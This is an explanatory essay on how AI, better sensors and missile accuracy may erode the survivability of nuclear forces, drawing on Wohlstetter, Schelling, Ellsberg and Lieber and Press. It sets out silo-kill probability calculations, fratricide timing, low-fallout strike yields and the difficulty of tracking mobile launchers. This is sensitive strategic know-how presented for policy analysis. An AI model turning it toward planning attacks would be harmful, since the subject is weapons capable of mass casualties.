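# How artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons affect nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

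## What does nuclear deterrence depend on, and where could AI change it?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive an attack to carry it out. Strategists call the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage a second-strike capability. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other even after being struck first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). The United States and the Soviet Union lived with MAD for decades, but *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes it as a condition both hoped to escape rather than a strategy. The paper grew out of workshops that RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US military, held in 2017 with specialists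 in nuclear weapons and AI.

Artificial intelligence matters to deterrence because much of deterrence depends on hiding weapons. A missile truck in a forest or a submarine in mid-ocean is safe as long as the enemy does not know where it is, and militaries have long wanted machines that can pick faint traces out of huge amounts of sensor data. AI could also change the danger of nuclear war without revealing where any weapon is, for instance by speeding up a conventional war or by giving a president bad advice in a crisis.

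### Why having the bomb is not enough

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at RAND, argued that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," so a peacetime count of weapons is a poor measure of deterrence. Most Western commentators in the 1950s thought deterrence was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. One journalist had written that even with ten thousand missiles, the Soviet Union would be insane to attack an America that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have roughly one chance in a million of surviving. He admitted that the information behind such estimates was precarious, but his main point does not depend on the exact odds.

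He had in mind a counterforce attack, which targets an enemy's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. A counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate effectively is called a disarming strike.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, and it must survive the attack. Leaders must then be able to decide to retaliate and transmit the order. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses and destroy targets that may be sheltered. A force that fails at any one of these does not deter. Most of the worry about AI concerns survival and the decision to retaliate, and these two requirements can conflict. Wohlstetter noted that submarines and airborne bombers survive well but are hard to reach with an order once the enemy has jammed signals and bombed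 communication centers. The systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders are known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and they are as much a target as the missiles.

### How states keep their weapons safe

Survivability is the likelihood that nuclear forces outlast an attack, and states have three main ways to raise it.

Hardening means protecting a missile with enough concrete and earth that only a very close explosion can wreck it, usually in an underground launch tube called a silo. Schelling (1980) explained why this helps in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. An aiming error of two or three miles hardly matters to someone attacking a large city, but an attacker with the same error may have to fire several times at a buried missile to land one shot close enough. Hardening therefore works only while the enemy's aim is poor. According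 to Geist and Lohn, better accuracy undermined silos long ago, which is why states moved weapons to places where an enemy would have to find them first.

Nuclear forces now survive mainly by concealment. Russia and China both have mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving and hiding. An SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles, does the same under water. Bombers are only partly protected in this way. They are easy targets on the ground, but crews on alert can get them into the air on warning, where they have no fixed location.

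Deterrence also depends on how many missiles the defender has. Schelling imagined an attacker whose missiles each have a 50-50 chance of destroying their target, and a defender who needs 100 missiles left over. To get below that number, the attacker needs a little over 200 shots if the defender starts with 200 missiles, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. A larger force is disproportionately hard to disarm because each extra round of shots only halves what is left.

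Schelling's example assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least cannot see which targets it has already destroyed. An attacker that can see this could fire 800 shots at 800 missiles, then 400 at the survivors, then 200 at those that remain, using 1,400 shots instead of 2,400. The defender might well launch between salvos, so the attacker could not count on disarming it. But the example shows that good enough surveillance weakens the protection a defender gets from having many missiles, as well as from hiding them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that better accuracy and better sensors have already made arsenals much more vulnerable than most people assume.

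Nine states have nuclear weapons in late 2026: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January, with 4,012 deployed on missiles and at air bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China had about 620 warheads, up from about 600 a year before, and more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than either Russia or the United States. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, writes of three nuclear "peers", which overstates China's position, since its stockpile is about a seventh of Russia's. New START, the last treaty that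 limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. On November 19 Trump, Putin and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) mentions no timetable and no plans for arms-control talks.

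### Three kinds of stability, and why they conflict

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed rival has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate or enter an arms race. Geist and Lohn divide it by timescale.

First-strike stability exists when no state can launch a surprise attack without serious fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike or escalate during a confrontation, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. In a crisis, leaders do not want to look weak and are moving forces to send signals. Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. It exists when neither side has a gap in its capabilities that is worth exploiting, so neither has to rush to build more.

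Vulnerable weapons are bad for all three. Wohlstetter and Schelling both used a gunfight in a Western to explain why. If whoever draws first is sure to win, two men who would both rather walk away may shoot anyway, because waiting is the most dangerous choice. Neither needs to hurry if both are sure to live long enough to shoot back. Schelling argued that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore thought Americans should find Soviet missile submarines reassuring, because a Soviet leadership that trusted its submarines had less reason to fire early. He wanted the US Navy to look hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed.

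Measures that strengthen one kind of stability can weaken another. A state that fears a surprise attack wants its retaliation to be fast, massive and certain. The surest way to avoid losing missiles in their silos is launch under attack, which means firing them after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. During a crisis, this leaves a leader a few minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Geist and Lohn call large automatic retaliation ideal against a surprise attack but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

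Russia may be a current example. Around 2000, on their account, Moscow expected its mobile ICBMs to keep its deterrent safe and planned to scrap its big silo-based missiles. It seems to have changed its mind as it grew more afraid that the United States could find the mobile launchers. It went back to a heavy silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and moved toward a posture close to launch under attack. This account infers Russian motives from outside, and the Sarmat is more than eight years late, with more failed test launches than successes, according to Kristensen and Korda. Still, the sequence is worrying because a threat to hidden weapons, real or feared, pushes their owner to be ready to launch sooner.

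Some designs ease the conflict. Wohlstetter praised the "fail-safe" rule for American bombers, which let crews take off on a doubtful warning but required them to turn back unless they received a definite order to continue. If the radio failed during a false alarm, the bombers would turn back. Missiles in flight have no equivalent safeguard that anyone would trust. Wohlstetter also conceded that alertness, dispersal and mobility, all of which protect a force against deliberate attack, raise the chance of accidental war.

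Arms-race stability creates its own problems. Schelling reasoned that large arsenals on both sides are harder to disarm than small ones, so cuts could in principle make a first strike more tempting. A capability that a state builds against one rival will also frighten others. Geist and Lohn give the example of American interest in tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, which Russia and China fear could develop into a threat to their own launchers.

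### When does striking first look like the smaller loss?

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg found a simple way to quantify this pressure. He considered a government that must either strike or wait, and that believes its rival will strike with probability *p*.

In an invented example, a government loses nothing if nobody strikes, 100 if its rival strikes first, and 90 if it strikes first itself, because the rival's surviving weapons come back at it. If *p* is the probability it assigns to a rival attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*, while striking has a certain loss of 90. Striking is the smaller loss only when *p* is above 0.9, so the government would have to be nearly sure that an attack was coming. This threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk", is the loss from striking first divided by the loss if the rival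 strikes first.

If this government acquires good counterforce weapons, so that few enemy missiles survive to retaliate, its loss from striking first drops to 30 and the threshold falls to 0.3. A suspicion that was harmless before may now be enough to start a war, even though nobody has become more aggressive.

The table adds some variations. Where peace itself carries a loss, that loss comes off both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

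| The government's situation | Loss if it strikes first | Loss if the rival strikes first | Loss if nobody strikes | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' forces are secure | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| It can destroy most of the rival's forces | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The rival can destroy most of its forces | 90 | 120 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both sides' forces are secure, but it is losing a conventional war | 90 | 100 | 20 | 0.875 |
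| It can destroy most of the rival's forces and is losing a conventional war | 30 | 100 | 20 | 0.125 |

The side with the vulnerable forces also becomes quicker to shoot (third row), since by waiting it could now lose its deterrent as well as its cities. Losing a conventional war barely changes the threshold while forces are secure, but more than halves it once one side can disarm the other. Wohlstetter had made the same point, arguing that a surprise attack might look like the lesser risk to a government facing disaster in a smaller war.

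Ellsberg also cared about the size of the margin. At *p* = 0.2, the expected loss from waiting is 20. If the loss from striking is 90, the margin is 70, and a false alarm would have to be very convincing to close it. If the loss from striking is 30, the margin is only 10.

His example was a plan to station unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy them without warning, but a lot to an American first strike. Both sides' thresholds would have fallen, and Soviet leaders would have had more reason to expect an attack. Submarines, hardened or mobile missiles and bombers on airborne alert have the opposite effect, because they protect the ability to retaliate without greatly improving a first strike.

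The model does not specify where *p* comes from. It depends partly on a guess about what the other side fears, including what it fears from one's own side. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears can reinforce each other until two governments that both want peace go to war. His example was an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

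Schelling's answer, which he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was less alarming than the picture. In his numerical game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked by surprise −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking against its own interest, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is below 0.5 on both sides, neither chooses to attack, and guessing at the other's thoughts does not add to the danger. If it is above 0.5 on either side, both attack at once. Schelling got the gradual spiral into war only when he made the players nervous instead of calculating, so that each man was more likely to shoot when frightened and the other could see it.

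Real governments are presumably some mixture. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a recent journal roundtable, goes further and rejects the assumption that leaders are rational, because people under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts. In any case, every number in these models is made up, so we can use them to infer the direction of the effects but not a real country's threshold.

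### The routes by which AI could matter

"AI" covers several technologies, and they touch different parts of this picture.

The route that has received the most attention is finding targets. It relies on image recognition, which might pick a missile truck out of a satellite photograph, and sensor fusion, which combines photographs, radar returns and radio intercepts into a single track. Both are part of ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the sensors and analysis that militaries use to find and follow targets. Geist and Lohn report that in the late 1980s an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bomber attacks on Soviet mobile launchers. The technology was not good enough. If modern systems are, they reduce the loss from striking first, and reducing that loss is what lowered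 the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3.

AI could also improve guidance in the last seconds of a weapon's flight, which might let conventional munitions destroy hardened silos. Geist and Lohn regard this as especially destabilizing because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a threat to use nuclear ones. The roundtable's introduction forecasts only "some additional risk" to mobile missiles and SSBNs from swarms of stealthy, long-range uncrewed craft combined with AI-enabled surveillance. Autonomy can also help the retaliating side. Russia has worked on a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself around American defenses.

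Faster conventional war is dangerous even if nuclear weapons become no easier to find. Many satellites, communication networks and missile launchers serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state that attacks them to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a disarming strike. When autonomous weapons and planning software shorten the time between moves, leaders have less time to work out what the attacker intends. In the model, both *p* and the harm from waiting increase.

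Finally, AI could inform the people who decide. Language models, which produce and summarize text, are the newest tools for this. Geist and Lohn, whose workshops predate today's public chatbots, discussed AI advisers as something that might exist by 2040. Such a system could do harm without controlling a weapon, simply by getting *p* wrong. It may invent facts, it has almost no real nuclear crises to learn from, and its users may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. The same tools might also help staff recognize a false alarm or better understand an adversary's intentions. The extent of their use is secret. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many NC3 systems, and that it is usually assumed to do support work such as predictive maintenance and training rather than targeting or advice in a crisis.

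A general AI that outperformed people at every kind of scientific and strategic work would affect all of these at once, but it remains hypothetical. Geist and Lohn set aside true superintelligence because they thought it would save or destroy humanity regardless of the nuclear balance. They concentrated on systems that are far better than people at some tasks but still make mistakes. For such systems, Perry World House argues, the speed of AI progress matters less than how quickly armed forces can work a new capability into their training, doctrine and routines, which usually takes years.

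## Why do Lieber and Press say that nuclear arsenals have become vulnerable?

In 2006, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press began making what is now the best-known argument that nuclear forces are losing their protection. Most of their evidence concerns missile guidance, satellites and radar rather than artificial intelligence. They treat AI as one more product of the same computer revolution.

### From American primacy to a general claim

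Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved, Russia's force had decayed, and China was modernizing slowly. They based their argument on an exchange model, which uses the forces on each side to calculate how many of the defender's weapons would survive an attack. Cold War analysts had used such models to show that nobody could escape mutual assured destruction (MAD). Lieber and Press ran one for Russia, the hardest case, and found that a disarming strike could succeed.

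*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on a website about Russian nuclear forces, stressed that this was a strong claim, because the attack had to destroy every Russian strategic launcher. It also called primacy a poorly defined and elusive goal.

Ten years later, in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) revised their claim that the United States appeared to seek nuclear primacy. They now thought it wanted "strategic primacy", the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces by any mix of means, including missile defense, submarine hunting, cyberattack and conventional strikes. Some critics denied that the United States wanted this. Lieber and Press replied that the government openly runs programs for "defeating WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), which they said was a friendlier name for the same activity.

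In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) shifted their focus from one country's lead to technology. They argued that technology is making all arsenals easier to attack, though not equally. In their view, rich states can keep their forces safe, though doing so is expensive, while weaker states with rich enemies will struggle. Lieber and Press reworked the article as a chapter of their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*.

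The book's title refers to a theory that the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz did much to develop. According to this theory, states with survivable arsenals are so secure that they no longer need arms races, allies or strategic territory. The United States and the Soviet Union still competed for all of these, which the theory's supporters blamed on misguided leaders and bureaucracies. Lieber and Press think the leaders were right to compete, because an arsenal that is safe today may be vulnerable in twenty years. That would explain the competition, but so would unfounded fears among leaders about their second-strike capability.

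### Hardening, hiding and numbers

The argument has a premise for each of the three ways to protect a force.

Accuracy defeats hardening. This is the premise that Lieber and Press support with the fullest calculations.

Lieber and Press say that better sensors defeat concealment. Drones and hidden sensors on the ground or seabed now supplement satellites, and today's sensors collect more kinds of signal and can watch a place continuously. The first American reconnaissance satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across, and their film might take weeks to reach an analyst. American spy satellites now reportedly resolve less than 4 inches and deliver pictures almost in real time. Concealment also fails more suddenly than hardening, because a hidden force can go from safe to defenseless almost overnight without its owner noticing. Lieber and Press say that this happened to Soviet missile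 submarines, which the US Navy trailed for parts of the Cold War. For missiles on land, they modeled how much of North Korea's road network could be watched by satellites and drones.

Lieber and Press expect states to respond with decoys, jamming and better routines, but they think the states trying to find the weapons will usually keep the advantage. Those states tend to be richer, and a measure that defeats one sensor often creates another weakness. For example, a launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders.

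Arms cuts remove redundancy, and stockpiles had fallen by about 80 percent since the end of the Cold War, which left attackers with fewer targets to destroy. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explained that cuts were safer when only nuclear weapons could destroy a silo. Equal cuts then removed the attacker's weapons along with the defender's, and because destroying each silo took more than one warhead, both sides could end up less vulnerable. Conventional missiles that can destroy nuclear targets change this, because a nuclear treaty does not limit them.

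This premise has held up least well, because China is restoring redundancy by building more warheads. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, themselves described China as on track to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The buildup does fit their prediction that states that fear a disarming strike will build more weapons.

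AI plays a small part in Lieber and Press's argument. Their 2017 article lists it after guidance systems, sensors, data processing and communication, and none of the article's numbers depend on it. By 2023 Press gave more weight to AI's role in finding targets. He acknowledged that early systems were easy to fool, but expected them to improve with more data and faster processors. This forecast affects the premise about sensing but not the one about accuracy.

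### The arithmetic of destroying a silo

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its warheads land. They compare this with the lethal radius (LR), the distance at which the warhead destroys the silo. The textbook formula for the chance that a working warhead destroys its target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

P is 50 percent if the two distances are equal, 94 percent if LR is twice the CEP, and 16 percent if LR is half the CEP. The formula assumes that shots scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, with no tendency to drift to one side.

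LR depends on the strength of the silo and the warhead's yield, or explosive power. Scientific American (1983) put it at roughly 300 meters for a half-megaton warhead against an American Minuteman silo. LR grows only with the cube root of yield. Glaser and Fetter (2005) note in *Counterforce Revisited* that a 1-kiloton nuclear weapon is a thousand times as powerful as a 1-ton conventional bomb but has a radius of destruction only five to ten times larger. To double LR/CEP, an attacker can either build a warhead with eight times the yield or halve the CEP.

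Lieber and Press assume a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and missiles that work 80 percent of the time. One of their cases is the Minuteman III, an American ICBM with a 335-kiloton warhead. Its CEP was 183 meters in 1985 and 120 meters after a guidance upgrade. Their results imply an LR of about 233 meters. In 1985, LR/CEP was therefore 1.27, and P, the chance that a working missile destroys the silo, was about 68 percent. Including the 80 percent reliability lowers that chance to 54 percent. With the same warhead and silo, the new guidance raises LR/CEP to 1.94, P to 93 percent, and the overall chance to 74 percent.

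Submarine missiles improved more. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article for policymakers, gives a single submarine-launched warhead about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. The full article gives 80 percent for 2017, probably because it assumes lower reliability. The Trident II missile with the 455-kiloton W88 warhead is so accurate that nearly every warhead that works will destroy the silo. Its chance of success is therefore about equal to its reliability, which the article sets at 80 percent in its baseline and 90 percent in a case Lieber and Press consider more realistic. Part of the improvement since 1985 comes from the larger warhead, because the 1985 figure is for the smaller W76.

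Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, roughly the number that held Russian ICBMs when Lieber and Press wrote. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, a silo survives both with probability (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the chance that one warhead destroys it.

| Attacking weapon | Chance per warhead | Silos left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | 166 |
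| Minuteman III, 1985 | 54% | 42 |
| Minuteman III, 2017 | 74% | 14 |
| Trident II with W88, 80% reliable | 80% | 8 |
| Trident II with W88, 90% reliable | 90% | 2 |

The drop from 166 to 2 covers only submarine missiles, so it overstates the change in American power as a whole. The United States would have used its ICBMs in 1985, and Lieber and Press start their own comparison from the figure of 42.

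The two surviving silos in the last row are an average, and the chance that none survives is only about 13 percent. Adding a third warhead per silo raises that chance to about 82 percent but requires 600 warheads. The United States reportedly had 384 W88s in 2016, too few even for two per silo.

A new fuse helped to close this gap. An altimeter checks whether the descending warhead is off course. If the warhead is about to fall short, the fuse detonates it at a lower height so that it flies a little farther, and if it is about to overshoot, the fuse detonates it earlier, above the target. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze*, point out that this makes the warhead more likely to destroy its target even though the missile is no more accurate. A decade earlier, they write, only about 20 percent of American submarine warheads could threaten hard targets.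 Lieber and Press calculate that the new fuse roughly triples the number of submarine warheads that are useful against silos, and that two W76s per silo would destroy all but one of the 200. They also describe rapid retargeting, in which commanders who see a missile fail after launch assign its target to another one. With retargeting and 90 percent reliability, no silos survive in their model.

### Fratricide

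For decades planners saw little point in sending more than two warheads at a silo because of fratricide, in which one warhead's detonation destroys or deflects another. The radiation, heat and blast can do this to a warhead that follows too closely, so an attacker has to space warheads at least three to five seconds apart. But a warhead aimed at a silo normally explodes near the ground and throws up debris, which after six to eight seconds has cooled into a dust cloud over the target. The cloud takes about 20 minutes to settle, and an incoming warhead moves so fast that a few grams of grit are enough to destroy it. A second warhead could arrive after the blast and before the dust cloud forms, but a third would probably fly into the cloud.

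Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved the problem of dust from one explosion protecting a silo from the next warhead. They divide shots into hits, misses and failures. A hit raises dust but also destroys the silo. A failure, such as a booster breakdown, usually means no explosion near the target and so no dust. Only a miss leaves an intact silo under a protective cloud. On the Minuteman III figures, misses fell from about 26 percent of shots in 1985 to about 6 percent in 2017, and for the W88 they are close to zero. With so few misses, a third warhead becomes useful again as insurance against failures.

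The reasoning is sound if missiles are as accurate in wartime as they are in tests. Lieber and Press admit that retargeting complicates the timing, because a replacement warhead may have to come in on a steep path to avoid dust from earlier explosions.

### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the two warheads' chances of failure is correct only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the whole 10 percent chance of failure in the table's last row comes from a single shared cause, such as a design flaw in the warhead or a wrong estimate of how strong Russian silos are. A second warhead then adds nothing. The average number of surviving silos rises from 2 to 20, but this average is misleading because the actual result is either no survivors or, with a 10 percent chance, all 200. A leader who would accept the risk of a few silos surviving might refuse a 10 percent chance that all of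 them do.

Missiles in a real force can fail from shared or separate causes, and nobody knows the proportions because no state has ever fired hundreds of long-range missiles at once. A shared aiming error would be especially bad for the attacker because it would bring back misses and, with them, fratricide.

Leitenberg (1985) had already raised these doubts in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*. He surveyed more than 40 examples of exchange models and concluded that most published estimates of a Soviet attack on American ICBMs greatly exaggerated the losses because they ignored major uncertainties. He thought the success of an American attack on Soviet silos was just as uncertain. Silo hardness alone could decide the outcome, since a moderately accurate missile that threatens a 300 psi silo may be nearly useless against a 2,000 psi one.

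The same kind of calculation had also made Americans fear for their own silos, and it affected US policy although nobody had tested it. *ICBM vulnerability*, a review in the *American Journal of Physics*, predicted that American silos would "certainly be vulnerable" to Soviet missiles by the mid-1990s. According to Podvig's *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008), an earlier version of this fear strongly influenced the US decision to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and hit Soviet silos in return.

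Lieber and Press call their results "simply the output of a model" and say that these show a trend better than they show the vulnerability of any particular arsenal. That is a fair defense of their claim that silos are less safe than they were in 1985, but a weaker one of their stronger statement that hardening "has been negated".

### Strikes with little fallout

Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy is weakening two restraints on disarming strikes. One is the risk to civilians, since an attack on silos with ordinary high-yield warheads could kill millions, some of them perhaps in allied or neutral countries. The other is fear of retaliation, since a leader has to expect that if the strike fails, the enemy will retaliate with its surviving weapons.

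Most of the long-range danger comes from fallout, which forms when a fireball draws in debris from the ground. A weapon that explodes high enough makes very little, but a high-yield weapon has to explode so low to crush a silo that it always produces fallout. Lieber and Press calculate that the largest weapon that can destroy a 3,000 psi target from high enough to produce very little fallout has a yield of 0.35 kilotons. For a 1,000 psi shelter, which might protect a mobile launcher, the limit is 50 kilotons. Such small weapons have to land very close to their targets. To be highly effective against a hard target, a 0.3-kiloton bomb needs a CEP of 10 to 15 meters, and a 5-kiloton missile warhead needs a CEP of about 50 meters.

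Lieber and Press used a Defense Department program to compare two simulated nuclear attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In the first, ten W88s exploded at ground level and killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. In the second, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploded in the air. They had a more than 95 percent chance of destroying each of the same sites, and caused about as many deaths as conventional operations would. Lieber and Press invented the locations because the real ones are secret, and the death toll stays low only if the sites are outside cities. North Korea could move weapons into cities to make an attack deadlier, though Lieber and Press reply that spies could plant sensors more easily there.

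In Ellsberg's model, fewer civilian deaths lower the threshold for striking first, to the extent that the attacker cares about them. How close the technology is to making such low-casualty strikes possible depends on the target. Lieber and Press thought the B61-12, a guided American bomb, would probably be accurate enough, but Press later estimated its accuracy without GPS at perhaps 30 meters. An aircraft also has to carry the bomb to its target, which is far easier over a small country with weak air defenses than over Russia. According to open sources, no intercontinental missile had a 50-meter CEP in 2017, although the new fuse might make up some of the difference.

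A strike on a nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons could avoid both fallout and breaking the nuclear taboo. In *Article Review 88*, a review of the counterforce article, Ludvik (2017) says conventional weapons may be the greater long-term threat, because governments that considered striking an enemy's nuclear weapons in past crises tended to prefer using conventional weapons. Lieber and Press had been more cautious about them the year before. The most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest nuclear weapon, so it needs a direct hit, which jamming or bad weather can prevent.

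### Launching before the warheads land

All of these calculations assume that the defender's missiles stay in their silos until the attack arrives. A state with working early warning could launch under attack, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. The dust cloud would not stop its missiles, because they climb slowly enough at first to pass through unharmed. Leitenberg thought it mattered "overwhelmingly" which side fired first and whether the other chose to ride out the attack.

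Lieber and Press acknowledge that their model leaves out launch under attack, in which a state fires its missiles before the incoming warheads land. Their partial answer is that the state may have too little time, because submarines can fire from close range and unexpected directions, and the new fuse may let their missiles fly a flatter, faster path without losing much accuracy. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a recent essay by pimpale, estimates that such missiles could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. If that is right, launch under attack is unreliable against the most dangerous kind of strike. Otherwise, accuracy alone cannot disarm a state that has good early warning and is prepared to launch on it. Press calls launch-on-warning policies dangerous and thinks a mix of hardened and mobile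 weapons can make them unnecessary.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas also challenged the article in a published exchange with Lieber and Press, *New Era or New Error?* (2018). Ludvik accepts that survivability is declining but finds the argument weaker for concealed forces than for silos. Because current data on submarines are secret, the evidence comes from the Cold War and does not show how vulnerable they are now. Lieber and Press's analysis of mobile launchers covers only North Korea, and they warn in a footnote against applying it directly to China or Russia. Press has since conceded part of this, writing that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely, but he maintains that its direction is clear.

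Ludvik also points out that small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable. Stronger enemies considered destroying them in several crises, but none did. He credits this restraint mainly to conventional deterrence, and also to alliances, norms and geography. Lieber and Press had already accepted that fear of retaliation would still deter most attacks. They worried about the extreme case, in which a state that is losing a conventional war threatens to use nuclear weapons or has begun to use them.

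The disagreement is partly about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack, and calculating how many silos would survive can't settle that. According to Press, one school, which includes Waltz, thinks even a small chance of losing a city or two will deter almost anyone. By that standard, an attack that leaves two of 200 silos intact has failed. Another school wants retaliation to be certain even against a desperate or enraged enemy, so two silos may be too few. Press notes that nearly all nuclear-armed governments have taken the second view about their own forces.

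Russia's silos are only one part of its arsenal, and better aim does not help an attacker find the rest. Even fixed sites can be hard to identify. Glaser and Fetter recall that inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war found that American bombing had missed most of the sites for weapons of mass destruction, and that the opening strike of the 2003 war was aimed at a command bunker that did not exist. Lieber and Press themselves call target intelligence, especially on mobile targets, the biggest remaining obstacle to counterforce.

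## Could AI find and destroy mobile missiles?

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a possible target, identify it, track it, pass its location to a weapon, strike before it moves too far, and confirm the result. A disarming strike requires doing this for nearly every launcher at about the same time.

AI helps most with identifying and tracking launchers, which are largely problems of sorting through data. It does little to shorten an attacking missile's flight time, which is a large part of what protects launchers deep inside Russia or China. Better sorting also has a limited effect because all six steps must succeed to destroy a launcher. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker destroys a given launcher only 53 percent of the time. Perfect identification would raise that to 59 percent.

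### Two early attempts

American planners in the Cold War could not track Soviet mobile launchers continuously. According to Geist and Lohn, the planners combined intelligence about how the Soviet Union usually moved its missiles with plans to bombard the areas where the launchers might be. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the late 1980s tried to automate this planning with expert systems, programs that follow rules written by human specialists. The programs would not have controlled any weapon, and other systems would have had to find the launchers. Geist and Lohn think the combined system would have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal if the United States had built it.

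In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies had "enormous difficulty" finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center summary of Lieber and Press's work, even though they had advanced sensors. That year the United States first deployed JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar detects moving vehicles over a wide area.

In the same war, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the software of the American Patriot defense system. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, write that Patriot needed eleven software modifications before it worked against these missiles. An army may have to make many such fixes during a war, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would not have time for them.

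The failure in 1991 is weak evidence about today, since radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have all improved. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the American think tank FPRI, found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile targets, but for different purposes. The United States wants to find missiles in North Korea, Iran and elsewhere, China mainly wants to track ships and aircraft, and Russia wants to disrupt NATO's movements.

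### Detecting a vehicle from space

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that the two coincide about 30 percent of the time over land. They checked a year of hourly weather at two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. All four were visible at once less than 1 percent of the time. More camera satellites would not change this.

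Radar works at night and through cloud. A satellite with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses its own motion to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives it sharp pictures of stationary objects. A second technique, ground moving target indication, detects moving vehicles by the slight change they cause in the frequency of the radar echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than a truck's does. Even so, Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometers per hour.

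For a long time the main obstacle was cost. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied constellations of radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The most capable design it examined had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles in a given area 40 to 67 percent of the time. Taking images of an area at one-meter resolution 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

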